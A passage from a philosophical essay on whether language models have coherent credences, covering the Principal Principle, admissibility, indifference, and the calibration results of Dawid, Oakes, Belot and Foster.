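The simplest explanation for incoherent answers is that the model has incoherent beliefs, and Matta and colleagues suggest a way to test this. If a model's confidence stays the same when the question or answer is reworded but still breaks the rules of probability, they attribute the incoherence to its beliefs. If rewording changes the confidence, the measurement may be at fault. Their own sampling estimates fail this test, differing by 16 percentage points on average between paraphrases of the same question. Jev does not clearly pass either. Its probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same when exactly one of the three labels applies, differed by 0.060 on average. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by about the same amount.

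The model might instead have coherent beliefs that the readout distorts. Qwen's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to less than 1, while its written probabilities summed to more than 1, so the choice of readout matters a great deal. If the model has a single set of credences, at least one of these readouts must be misleading. But since both were incoherent, anyone who thinks the model's beliefs are coherent has to say that both readouts were faulty, and no third readout has yet shown coherent beliefs.

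Keeling and Street argue that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence, because chance affects which tokens the model produces. But in 95 per cent of cases in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability all five times it was asked, and averaging the five answers reduced its incoherence only slightly. Chance therefore explains little of the incoherence for this model and task.

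The remaining possibility is that the model has no stable degree of belief and works out a new number each time from whatever is in the prompt. This would explain why GPT-OSS-120B gives steady answers to a fixed question but different ones after a remark about coffee, and why its answers are consistent with one another when it sees all the questions at once. The numbers could still be meaningful. People also work out many of their probabilities on the spot, and a forecaster who always did so in the same way from the same evidence would be as coherent as one who looked them up. GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.002 of coherence on the plain stock questions.

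Pal and colleagues think that faulty readouts and unstable beliefs both contribute to the gap between what models say and what they do. The models' choices of which side to bet on had a correlation of about 0.9 between the two goals, which hints at something stable. But the models saw the same market price both times, so they may just have reacted to it in the same way. Stronger evidence of a belief would be a single readout that is coherent across differently worded questions and predicts how the model bets, when it searches and which answers it defends.

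## The Principal Principle and its limits

A language model could have coherent credences and act on them consistently while being certain of many false claims. The Principal Principle rules out some coherent credences by connecting them to chances in the world. It requires anyone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information about it, to have a credence equal to that chance.

### Lewis's questions about a coin

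David Lewis introduced the Principal Principle in 1980, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, with a series of questions about a coin toss scheduled for noon. He argues that if a person is sure the chance of heads is 50 per cent and knows nothing else relevant, their credence in heads should be 50 per cent.

Suppose the person also knows that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that copies of it land heads about 90 per cent of the time. If they remain sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, their credence should still be 50 per cent, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance, and they are already sure of that. Staying sure after 86 heads may be unreasonable, but Lewis was asking what someone who does stay sure should believe about the next toss.

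In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin landed heads. The person's credence in heads should then rise to close to 100 per cent, even though the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

Lewis's principle covers all these cases:

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning a set of credences someone could reasonably hold before getting any evidence. A is the outcome, and E is any other admissible evidence compatible with the chance claim. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. The record of earlier tosses is admissible, but the witness's report is not. Lewis held that facts about the past are admissible as a rule, and so are facts about how chances depend on the past. He did not fully define admissibility, but he pointed out that the principle would never apply if nothing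 were admissible and would be inconsistent if everything were.

### The crystal ball

Without its restriction to admissible evidence, the Principal Principle can conflict with the probability axioms. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, imagines a reliable crystal ball that shows the next toss of a fair coin landing heads. The unrestricted principle would require a credence of 0.5 in heads, but if the evidence entails heads, the axioms require a credence of 1. With the restriction, the principle doesn't apply to this case, and someone who sees the image can believe that the coin will land heads.

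Some philosophers doubt that a crystal ball could be informative while the chance stayed at 0.5. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, argues that if the ball is infallible and has already shown heads, the past guarantees heads, so the chance is already 1. If people only imagine that the ball is infallible, it is irrational for them to be certain of heads while knowing that the chance is 0.5. Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, similarly argues that a trustworthy oracle gives people information about the chance, while one that has merely been lucky gives them no reason to change their credence. Hoefer, by contrast, assigns chances to kinds of events. On his view, a fair coin toss has a 0.5 chance of landing heads whatever anyone has seen, so he needs the restriction to admissible evidence.

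Schwarz also derives a more precise test, on which E is admissible for A if the chance of A given E equals the chance of A. For example, a witness who is right nine times in ten might report that a fair coin landed heads. The chance of heads given that report is 0.9 rather than 0.5, so the report is inadmissible.

A different problem led Lewis and Ned Hall to propose a New Principle in 1994. Lewis wanted chances to depend on the pattern of events over the whole history of the world. In a simple version, a coin's chance of heads is the share of heads among all the tosses it will ever have. If it is tossed only ten times and lands heads on five, the chance of heads on each toss is 0.5, and the chance of ten heads is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But ten heads would have made the chance of heads 1, so someone who knows that it is 0.5 can rule out ten heads. The old principle therefore requires a credence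 of 1 in 1,024 in an outcome to which the probability axioms require a credence of 0.

Under the New Principle, credence should equal the chance of the outcome given the truth about what the chances are. In the example, that truth implies that exactly five tosses land heads, so credence should be 0 for ten heads and still 0.5 for heads on any one toss. The change therefore makes little difference to ordinary forecasts of single events.

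### Averaging over unknown chances

People rarely know a chance exactly. In Lewis's last question, someone has a credence of 27 per cent that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. Their credence in heads should be

0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

The general rule has two steps. If an agent is coherent, its credence in A is the average of its credences in A given each possible chance, weighted by how likely it thinks each chance is. By the Principal Principle, its credence in A given that the chance is x is x itself. Therefore

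C(A) = Σ C(the chance of A is x) × x.

The right side is the expected chance of A. Coherence supplies the averaging, and the Principal Principle supplies the numbers to average.

Suppose a factory has two machines that look the same. On each run, one has a 0.4 chance of producing a working part and the other has a 0.8 chance. Someone picks a machine by tossing a fair coin, and an AI system has to state the probability that its next run produces a working part. The expected chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the system should state 0.6.

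Observed frequencies can change this number by changing the system's credence in each chance. Suppose seven of the first ten runs succeed. By the Principal Principle, the system's credence in that sequence is 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ if it has the better machine and 0.4⁷ × 0.6³ if it has the worse one. The first figure is about 4.7 times the second, so its credence that it has the better machine rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and its credence that the next run will succeed rises to about 0.73. This differs from the observed frequency of 0.7 because neither machine has a chance of 0.7. If 70 of 100 runs succeeded, the odds in favour of the better machine would be more than five million to one, and the system should state almost exactly 0.8.

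With a wider range of possible chances, credence does move towards the observed frequency. Lewis shows that after enough coin tosses, a person will place most of their credence on chances close to the share of heads, unless they started out heavily biased against those chances.

### Why a credence of 0.6 can be miscalibrated

Now suppose the system never sees any results and states 0.6 for each of 1,000 runs of the machine. About 400 runs will succeed if it has the worse machine and about 800 if it has the better one. Either way, the stated probability will differ from the frequency of success by about 20 percentage points. The system can be almost certain of this in advance, but it doesn't know whether its number is too high or too low.

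If someone instead tosses the coin again before every run and uses the machine it selects, about 600 runs will succeed and the system will be well calibrated. In both cases, its credence about each run and the expected share of successes are 0.6, but in the first case one unknown fact, the identity of the machine, affects all 1,000 runs.

The system could try for better calibration in the first case by stating 0.8 throughout. This would give it an even chance of matching the frequency closely, but it would be off by about 40 percentage points if it had the worse machine. Its expected Brier score would be worse (higher) than if it didn't take this gamble.

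| Stated probability | If the chance is 0.4 | If the chance is 0.8 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

A system can therefore be coherent, follow the Principal Principle and state the best number available to it, and still be badly miscalibrated over 1,000 statements. Something similar could happen to a language model that answers many medical questions from one reference work whose reliability it cannot judge. Forecasting with feedback is a different problem, because a system that received the results as it went along could correct its number.

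### Facts that are already settled

Most questions that researchers use to test language models are not about future events. The Principal Principle is much less useful for these questions, because Lewis's chances change with time and end at 0 or 1 once the outcome is settled. In his example, someone walks through a labyrinth and tosses a coin at every fork to choose a path. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 per cent at 11:00, 26 per cent at 11:30 and 78 per cent at 11:45. Once they reach the centre at 11:49, it stays at 100 per cent.

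The Principal Principle doesn't determine how confident a system should be about a settled fact that it doesn't know. The Danube is longer than the Dnieper, so the chance that it is longer is 1. A system that doesn't know this is unsure whether the chance is 1 or 0. If its credence that the chance is 1 is 0.7, the expected chance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the credence it started with. A credence of 0.2 would satisfy the principle equally well. The principle also leaves open how confident a system should be that a lesion in a photograph is malignant or that the next line of a proof is valid.

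The chance an event had before it happened can sometimes still guide credence. Hoefer describes a bet on a coin that he tossed yesterday, with the result written on a slip of paper. Someone who has learned nothing about the result should still have a credence of 0.5 in heads, because that was the chance just before the toss. But nobody knows what chance the Danube had, millions of years ago, of becoming the longer river. Even if somebody did, that chance wouldn't settle a language model's credence, because the model's training data includes text about the lengths of the two rivers, which is inadmissible evidence like the witness's report.

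### Direct inference from the system's record

One could replace the missing chance with a frequency. In what philosophers call direct inference, a person bases their credence in a single case on a known frequency in a class that includes it. Reichenbach defended a version of this, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg later built a theory of probability around it. In Kyburg's theory, the result can be an interval if the frequency is known only roughly. Lewis remarked that his principle resembles direct inference, except that it concerns chances.

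Suppose 620 of the last 1,000 answers a system gave at 70 per cent confidence were right. If it now answers "the Danube" at 70 per cent and has no information that distinguishes this answer from the others, direct inference gives a credence of 0.62 that the answer is right. Unlike the number obtained from the expected chance, this one is based on observed outcomes.

But the question gives the system information that distinguishes this answer from its others. The system may have a better record on geography than on medicine, and choosing a reference class is no easier here than when testing calibration. It may also have figures of about 2,850 and 2,200 kilometres for the two rivers, which should count for much more than its record on unrelated questions.

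Direct inference can also produce incoherent credences. Suppose the same system answers "the Dnieper" at 70 per cent when another user reverses the order of the rivers. Both answers belong to the class in which 62 per cent were right, so direct inference assigns a credence of 0.62 to each river being the longer, and the two add up to 1.24. A system with access to both answers could put contradictory pairs in a separate class, but one that handles each conversation separately would not detect the conflict.

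### Chances made of frequencies

Hoefer's theory of chance would let a settled question have a chance other than 0 or 1. On this theory, a chance is a feature of the overall pattern of actual events. It exists where a well-defined set-up, such as a fair coin toss, leads to outcomes that look random and occur with a stable frequency. Such chances can exist even if the laws of physics determine everything that happens.

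Hoefer's chances need not equal frequencies exactly. Perhaps nobody has ever built a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but the chance of the ball landing in any one slot would be 1/43, because the wheel would have the same symmetry as existing wheels. Some frequencies also aren't chances. Hoefer's train to work has an objective chance of being on time if its arrival times scatter randomly around a stable average. If the train is nearly always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and its record also drifts over the years, there is an overall frequency of punctual arrivals, but probably no such chance exists.

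A language model's answers at 70 per cent confidence could count as one of these set-ups, and the river answer might then have a 0.62 chance of being right. But many models' records may be more like the irregular train's. Their accuracy differs between subjects, their stated probabilities can change when a user mentions coffee, and developers often replace them. A tester would have to show that the frequency was stable before treating it as a chance.

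Even a stable frequency may not apply once more is known about the case. Hoefer considers the chance that Mrs K., a 39-year-old woman picked at random from one area, will develop breast cancer within a year. There may be one chance for all women of her age and another for those who have breast-fed. Someone who knows that Mrs K. has breast-fed should use the second, because this fact is inadmissible with respect to the first. Hoefer argues that one person's history contains too few events to form the pattern needed for a personal chance. A single question about two rivers has the same problem, so the theory can supply a number for a class of answers but not for that one question given all the information the model has.

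### Drawing the question at random

Selecting the question at random also introduces a chance. Hoefer describes a school yearbook whose pages each have about 25 photographs of girls and 23 of boys. If someone picks a photograph at random from a random page, the chance that it shows a girl is about 52 per cent, and it is reasonable to bet on a girl at even money. But nobody would rely on this chance after seeing the photograph.

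Suppose a box contains 1,000 cards with a claim on each, and 700 of the claims are true. If one card is drawn at random, the chance that its claim is true is 0.7, so an AI system that knows the proportions but hasn't seen the card should have a credence of 0.7 in the claim. The system then reads the card, which says "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper". The claim is true, so given that this card was drawn, the chance of having drawn a true claim is 1. The wording is inadmissible by Schwarz's test because it changes the relevant chance from 0.7, and the original chance no longer determines what the system's credence should be.

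Even if the system learned nothing useful from the card, say because the claim was in a language it couldn't read, the Principal Principle alone wouldn't justify a credence of 0.7. That credence would still seem sensible, but the system would also have to judge that the unreadable words gave it no reason to favour either answer. The chance of the draw is more useful to a tester, who can pick one of a model's benchmark answers at random, without looking at it, and use the model's overall accuracy as the probability that the answer is right.

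### Attempts to justify the principle

Lewis's main evidence for the principle was that his answers about the coin seem obviously right. Hoefer tries to give a reason for following it. On Hoefer's theory, if the chance of success in some set-up is 0.7, about 70 per cent of its trials in the history of the world succeed, and the successes are spread fairly evenly. Someone who guesses that 70 per cent of the next 100 trials will succeed will therefore be close at most times and places, and their errors in either direction will roughly cancel out. Only someone who knew the results of those trials in advance could do reliably better.

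Hoefer avoids claiming that the guess will *probably* be close, since he would then have to explain this probability. But a person who has to guess today still needs some reason to treat today as one of the many times when the guess works rather than one of the few when it fails, and that reason looks like another case of direct inference.

The problem is worse if chances are physical dispositions, as Popper thought. A chance of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that close to 70 per cent of trials will succeed. It only gives such a frequency a high chance. We can conclude that people should expect that frequency only if we assume that they should expect what has a high chance, which is the Principal Principle again. Strevens (1999) went further in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* and, according to Hoefer, denied that anyone could justify the principle on any view of chance. Strevens did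 prove that following it is a winning betting strategy if the frequency turns out closer to the chance than the odds on offer are, but it remains in doubt whether people have a reason to expect that.

Richard Pettigrew took a different approach in 2012 by adapting Joyce's accuracy argument for coherence. Joyce measured how far credences are from the truth, and Pettigrew measured how far they are from the chances. Take a system that has a credence of 0.5 that it has the better of the two machines but a credence of 0.7, instead of 0.6, that the next run will succeed. Its two credences are coherent but violate the Principal Principle. Credences of 0.53 in the better machine and 0.612 in success obey it, since 0.47 × 0.4 + 0.53 × 0.8 = 0.612. They are also closer to the chances, by summed squared distance, whichever machine it is:

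| Machine, with the chances of success and of its being the better one | Credences 0.7 and 0.5 | Credences 0.612 and 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse machine: 0.4 and 0 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.340 | 0.212² + 0.53² ≈ 0.326 |
| Better machine: 0.8 and 1 | 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.260 | 0.188² + 0.47² ≈ 0.256 |

Pettigrew showed that credences that violate the principle can always be improved in this way. He assumes that credences should be close to the chances. If the next run succeeds, 0.7 was closer to the truth than 0.612, so someone who cares only about the truth has no guarantee of doing better by switching to 0.612. Anyone who accepts the chances as the target has already accepted much of what the principle requires. The result is still useful because it shows that anyone who wants their credences to be near the chances, but doesn't know the chances, has to follow the principle.

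### Objective Bayesianism

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends objective Bayesianism, which requires people's credences to be coherent, to agree with known chances, and to be spread as evenly as the evidence allows. Gallow (2020), in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, describes the rule as picking a probability function that meets the constraints from the evidence and is otherwise even, or sufficiently even. Williamson measures evenness by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all the possibilities have the same probability. If people know only that a die has a 0.5 chance of landing on six, they should give each of the other five numbers a credence of 0.1. If they know only that an event's chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, the most even credence is 0.6.

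Williamson calls agreement with known chances "calibration", but a system can meet this requirement without matching outcome frequencies. In the factory example, a system that gives 0.6 for every run of an unknown machine is consistent with all its information about the chances, but its stated confidence will still be about 20 percentage points from the outcome frequency.

The rule also applies to settled facts. A system with no evidence about the two rivers should have a credence of 0.5 that the Danube is longer. But a language model has usually read something relevant. The rule is hard to apply to a mixture of atlases, school essays and forum posts, because someone first has to decide how those sources constrain the model's credence.

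### Whether the principle implies indifference

Many philosophers accept the Principal Principle but reject the principle of indifference, which requires people without evidence to divide their credence equally between the possibilities. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, argue that accepting the first principle commits one to the second. If they are right, anyone who wants credences to follow known chances must also accept a credence of 0.5 in simple claims about which they have no evidence.

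Their example has two medical-style tests, each with a positive or negative result. The chance that test A is positive is 0.8, and nothing is known about test F. They propose two conditions on admissibility:

1. Learning that F is positive leaves the credence that A is positive at 0.8, because nothing connects the tests.
2. Learning that the two tests have the same result also leaves it at 0.8, because nothing is known about F.

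Let f be the credence that F is positive. By the first condition, the credence that both tests are positive is 0.8f, and the credence that both are negative is 0.2(1 − f). The credence that A is positive, given that the results match, is therefore

0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)).

By the second condition this must equal 0.8, which is true only if f is 0.5.

The calculation is correct, so the dispute is about the second condition. Pettigrew rejects it in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, a blog post, and in a 2017 paper with the same title. If someone starts with a credence of 0.9 that F is positive, learning that the results match should raise their credence in A from 0.8 to about 0.97. The match is evidence about A that doesn't come from A's chance, so it is inadmissible. Pettigrew also gives a counterexample to the conclusion. As far as a person without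 evidence knows, the chance that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour could be anything from 0 to 1. They can spread their credence unevenly over these chances, so that their credence that the sample will decay isn't 0.5, and still follow the Principal Principle.

Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, reply that a credence of 0.9 in F would be arbitrary, and that arbitrary credences shouldn't decide which evidence is admissible. In their example, a goat farmer knows that the next goat, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown, and then learns that Ashley will be the same colour as another goat, Francis. The farmer knows nothing about Francis's colour. They think it obvious that the farmer's credence that Ashley will be brown should stay at 0.7.

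They also object that Pettigrew's definition of admissibility makes the principle too weak. Suppose someone knows that a coin toss in Quito has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and also knows the time of tomorrow's high tide at a distant beach. Under Pettigrew's definition, this person could have a credence of 0.99 in heads if their initial credences linked the coin to the tide. This is a real problem, but it supports only the first condition, which treats unconnected facts as irrelevant, and does not establish the second. By the algebra, given the first condition, the second holds only for someone whose credence in F is already 0.5, so anyone who doubts indifference has the same reason to doubt the second condition. Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, reach the related conclusion that Hawthorne and colleagues' result follows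 without anything resembling the Principal Principle.

Gallow argues that the principle of indifference and the Principal Principle are incompatible. Suppose there are only two claims to consider, that A is true and that the chance of A is 1/3. There are four combinations of true and false, and indifference gives each combination a credence of 1/4. Given that the chance of A is 1/3, the credence in A is then 1/2, but the Principal Principle requires it to be 1/3.

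Gallow's argument applies to indifference over complete combinations. Hawthorne and colleagues defend only a credence of 1/2 in each simple claim, and credences of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 in the four combinations can satisfy both this and the Principal Principle. Williamson responds differently, with a theory in which a person who learns that the chance of A is 1/3 adopts a credence of 1/3 because the new evidence requires it, whatever their earlier conditional credence was. Gallow objects that this replaces Lewis's principle, which is about initial conditional credences, with a different rule about how to respond to learning a chance.

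## Whether a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated

The coherent system that gave 0.6 to every run of an unknown machine was almost sure of being miscalibrated, but it never saw any results. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

### Dawid's theorem

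Each evening, Dawid's forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, knowing whether it rained on every earlier day and anything else they have learned. They begin with a single coherent, though not necessarily sensible, probability distribution over everything they might ever observe, and update it by conditionalization.

A tester then picks a set of days and compares the share on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. The tester can use only information available when each forecast is made, such as whether the forecast is near 30 per cent, whether the day is a Monday, or whether the previous day was wet. Picking the days on which it rains is not allowed, because the share would be 100 per cent whatever the forecasts were. According to the theorem, if the set never stops growing, the forecaster gives probability 1 that the gap between the share and the average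 forecast will shrink to zero. For days with a forecast near 30 per cent, a gap that shrinks to zero is ordinary calibration.

The event can also differ from day to day, and the forecaster may choose it. For example, each day they might give a temperature range and be 75 per cent confident that the next day's high will fall within it. They must then be certain that 75 per cent of their ranges will be correct in the long run. The theorem therefore covers a system's confidence in its own answers as well as its probabilities for fixed claims.

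### Why the errors average out

Let the forecast error be the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. The proof begins with four observations, all from the forecaster's point of view:

1. Each error has an expected value of zero. After a forecast of 0.3, the error is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, and 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.
2. The tester's selection doesn't change this, because the tester decides before the outcome is known.
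3. Errors on different days are uncorrelated. When the forecaster makes Friday's forecast, they already know Thursday's error, and Friday's expected error is zero whatever Thursday's was.
4. The variance of an error is at most 1/4. Since the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n).

The standard deviation of the average error is therefore at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. Without feedback, the errors could be correlated, and their average might not shrink.

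This shows only that a large gap is improbable on any particular late day. To prove the full theorem, that the gap eventually becomes small and stays small, Dawid divides the first error in the test set by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this running total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. By the martingale convergence theorem, a running total settles at a finite value with probability 1 if its variance is bounded and its next step always has an expected value of zero. If the average error stayed near 0.1, the total would instead grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit. The average error must therefore go to zero.

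### A forecaster that only counts

Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who treats each day as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and who initially spreads their credence evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. After r wet days out of n, their forecast for the next day is

(r + 1)/(n + 2).

The forecaster starts by giving rain a probability of 1/2. After 7 wet days in 10, they state 8/12, or about 0.67. After 700 wet days in 1,000, they state 701/1,002, or about 0.70.

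If the share of wet days converges, this forecaster will be calibrated in fact, not just in their own opinion. If it converges to 70 per cent, so do the forecasts, and nearly all of them will be close to the observed frequency. The forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather to achieve this. If wet and dry days alternated forever, the forecasts would approach 50 per cent and it would rain half the time. But a tester who checked only the days after a wet day would find that it never rained on them. The forecaster gave this result a probability of zero, since the theorem applies to that test set too.

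### Dawid's dilemma

Dawid thought the theorem counted against coherence as a universal standard, because forecasters are often miscalibrated in practice and no realistic forecaster is certain of being an exception. Suppose that each evening a coherent forecaster states a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. To them, whether the maximum exceeds the stated figure is like the toss of a fair coin. If it does so on 80 of the first 100 days, they gave that result a probability of less than one in a billion. They must still give a 50 per cent probability to the next day's maximum exceeding the figure they state for it.

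A forecaster who follows the usual advice to correct miscalibrated probabilities is being incoherent. Suppose it rained on only 20 per cent of the days to which they gave 30 per cent, so they plan to say 20 the next time they are inclined to say 30. They will already know this record when they arrive at 30, so they would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence.

The forecaster's certainty also commits them to regarding as fair a bet that pays nothing if they turn out to be calibrated and loses them money if they don't. De Finetti's standard permits this because it rules out only sure losses. A stricter principle, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. Dawid accepts exceptions for events that can reasonably be ignored, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, but he doesn't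 think miscalibration is such an event.

He recommended that forecasters test their own probability distribution against outcomes and replace it when it fails, as they would with an outside forecasting system. He admitted that this is incoherent and that he could find no clear principles for when to do it. The replacement may also be no better calibrated.

### Doubting the model but not the forecast

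In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed Dawid's interpretation of it. He argued that nobody else has to share a coherent forecaster's confidence. Someone could coherently be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

Kadane also pointed out that the theorem assumes the forecaster's initial distribution covers everything they might ever learn, including future meteorological theories, and specifies how each discovery would change their forecasts. It also assumes they never forget anything relevant. Nobody can meet these conditions, but a forecaster who did would already have decided how to respond to 80 warm days in 100, and would have no reason to change their mind when it happened. This is a good defense of an ideal forecaster, but a real forecaster's numbers only approximate such a distribution, so a bad record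 might show that the approximation was poor.

Kadane also objected that no finite record determines a long-run limit, and that Dawid was vague about which records should persuade a forecaster that they are miscalibrated. These objections are less convincing, because Dawid had already suggested using long finite records to which the forecaster gave a probability near zero, and the bound of 1/(2√n) shows that many such records exist.

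A forecaster can respond coherently to a bad record if they allowed for that possibility from the start. Suppose a weather model gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on certain days. The forecaster is 90 per cent confident that the model is right about those days and 10 per cent confident that it really rains on 70 per cent of them. Their first forecast should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88. If it rains on 14 of the first 20 such days, the evidence favours the second possibility by about 22 to 1, and the forecast falls to about 0.76. The forecaster has in effect recalibrated the weather model without becoming incoherent. But the theorem now applies to the blended forecasts, so a coherent forecaster must be certain that these will be calibrated in the long run, even if they doubt every model they use.

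In 1985 Seidenfeld instead argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run. But outcomes can still distinguish between forecasters who are equally sure of their calibration. Someone certain that it will rain only on odd-numbered days is as sure of being calibrated as someone who forecasts from a count of past wet days, and rain on a single even-numbered day shows that the first person was certain of something false.

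Frank Lad went further in *The calibration question* (1984) and argued that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. He redefined calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and showed that on this definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. This removes the conflict between the two standards, but only by making calibration useless as an additional test, since the odd-day forecaster would pass it. Lad also allowed forecasters to blame a bad run on luck if they weighed this against the possibility that they knew too little.

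### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could adjust to their own record well enough to be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes ruled it out in a one-page note, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). For any coherent forecaster, he described a process that produces rain with a probability different from the one they state. If the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, the process adds 50 points to it, so a forecast of 30 per cent leads to rain 80 per cent of the time. If the forecast is higher, the process uses the forecast probability of no rain, so a forecast of 90 per cent leads to rain 10 per cent of the time. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability they keep using.

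In a comment on Oakes's note, Dawid gave an even simpler example. It rains whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and stays dry otherwise. These are the first six days for the forecaster who only counts:

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Wet |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Wet |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | Dry |
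| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | Wet |

Dry and wet days alternate, and it rains every time the forecast is below 50 per cent and never when it is exactly 50 per cent. The weather doesn't have to react to the forecasts, because anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can write out the whole sequence in advance.

The forecaster's failure depends on where the tester puts the edges of the bins. The forecasts below 50 per cent get closer to it over time. A tester with one bin from 45 to 55 per cent would eventually put nearly all the days in that bin and find that it rained on half of them.

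### The charge of immodesty

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences. Belot strengthened this result in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), proving that miscalibration is typical in a topological sense. A coherent forecaster is nevertheless certain that its own forecasts will be calibrated.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a game that explains the topological sense of "typical". Two players take turns adding blocks of outcomes to a growing sequence. A property is typical if the second player can make sure that the resulting infinite sequence has it, whatever the first player does. To make a forecaster miscalibrated, the second player can follow Dawid's rule, with rain when the forecast is below 50 per cent and no rain otherwise, for long enough to outweigh all the earlier outcomes. After each of these blocks,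 the forecaster will be out by roughly 50 points or more, either on the days with forecasts below 50 per cent or on the rest. The first player can then add outcomes that restore calibration, but the second player can undo this on the next turn.

*Bayesian Orgulity* makes a similar complaint about learning the truth. Suppose an agent sees a string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether it will eventually repeat. Whatever coherent credences the agent starts with, it will fail to settle on the right answer for infinitely many strings, yet it gives the set of all these strings probability zero. Changing its initial credences would at best swap some failures for others. Belot calls it a "bizarre limitation" that such an agent is not allowed to think there is any chance of being fooled in the long run. He presents the argument as related to Dawid's but sharper.

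Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological standard is self-defeating, because it requires extreme opinions about matters such as the long-run behavior of observed frequencies. In the game, the second player can keep adding long wet blocks and long dry ones, so a typical sequence has no stable frequency of rain. Anyone who expected the weather to be typical in this sense would have to be sure in advance that the frequency of rain never settles. They show that "typical" need not mean "likely", but they don't explain why a forecaster should be barred from giving even a small probability to failing to be calibrated.

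In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga responds by weakening the axioms. Dawid's and Belot's results assume countable additivity, which extends the third probability axiom from two exclusive claims to an endless list of them. Without this assumption, a forecaster can coherently doubt their long-run success. Suppose they believe that someone picked a whole number N, tossed a fair coin N times, and recorded heads for ever after. They give each value of N a probability of zero, which countable additivity would forbid, because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero rather than 1. After any finite number of results, they are certain that the Nth toss is still to come, so they always give the next result a 50 per cent probability of being heads. But they are also certain that every result will be heads from some point on, so they are certain that they will be miscalibrated.

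Under Elga's answer, a coherent forecaster can doubt that she will be calibrated in the infinite long run, but not over any record a person could see. The bound of 1/(2√n) holds without countable additivity, so the forecaster in the example still expects to be within about half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses. Dawid had expected his general conclusion to hold without countable additivity too.

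In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against people whose credences are precise numbers, but argues that it doesn't apply neatly to people whose credences are imprecise, such as a range from 60 to 80 per cent. His point is little help to a system that has to state a single figure.

### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's opponent can make any forecaster who follows a fixed rule miscalibrated. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence, as Foster and Hart (2025) recount in *Proper Calibeating*. The opponent may know the forecaster's method, but must set the next outcome without seeing the random choice.

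Foster published a simple version of the method in 1999. The forecaster divides the probabilities into ranges of 10 points and records how often it rained when the forecast fell in each one. If a range is unused, or its share of wet days lies inside it, the forecaster states a probability in that range. Otherwise every range has had either too many wet days or too few. The lowest range must have had too many, because its share can't be below 0%, and the highest must have had too few, because its share can't be above 100%. So there must be two neighbouring ranges where the lower has had too many and the upper too few.

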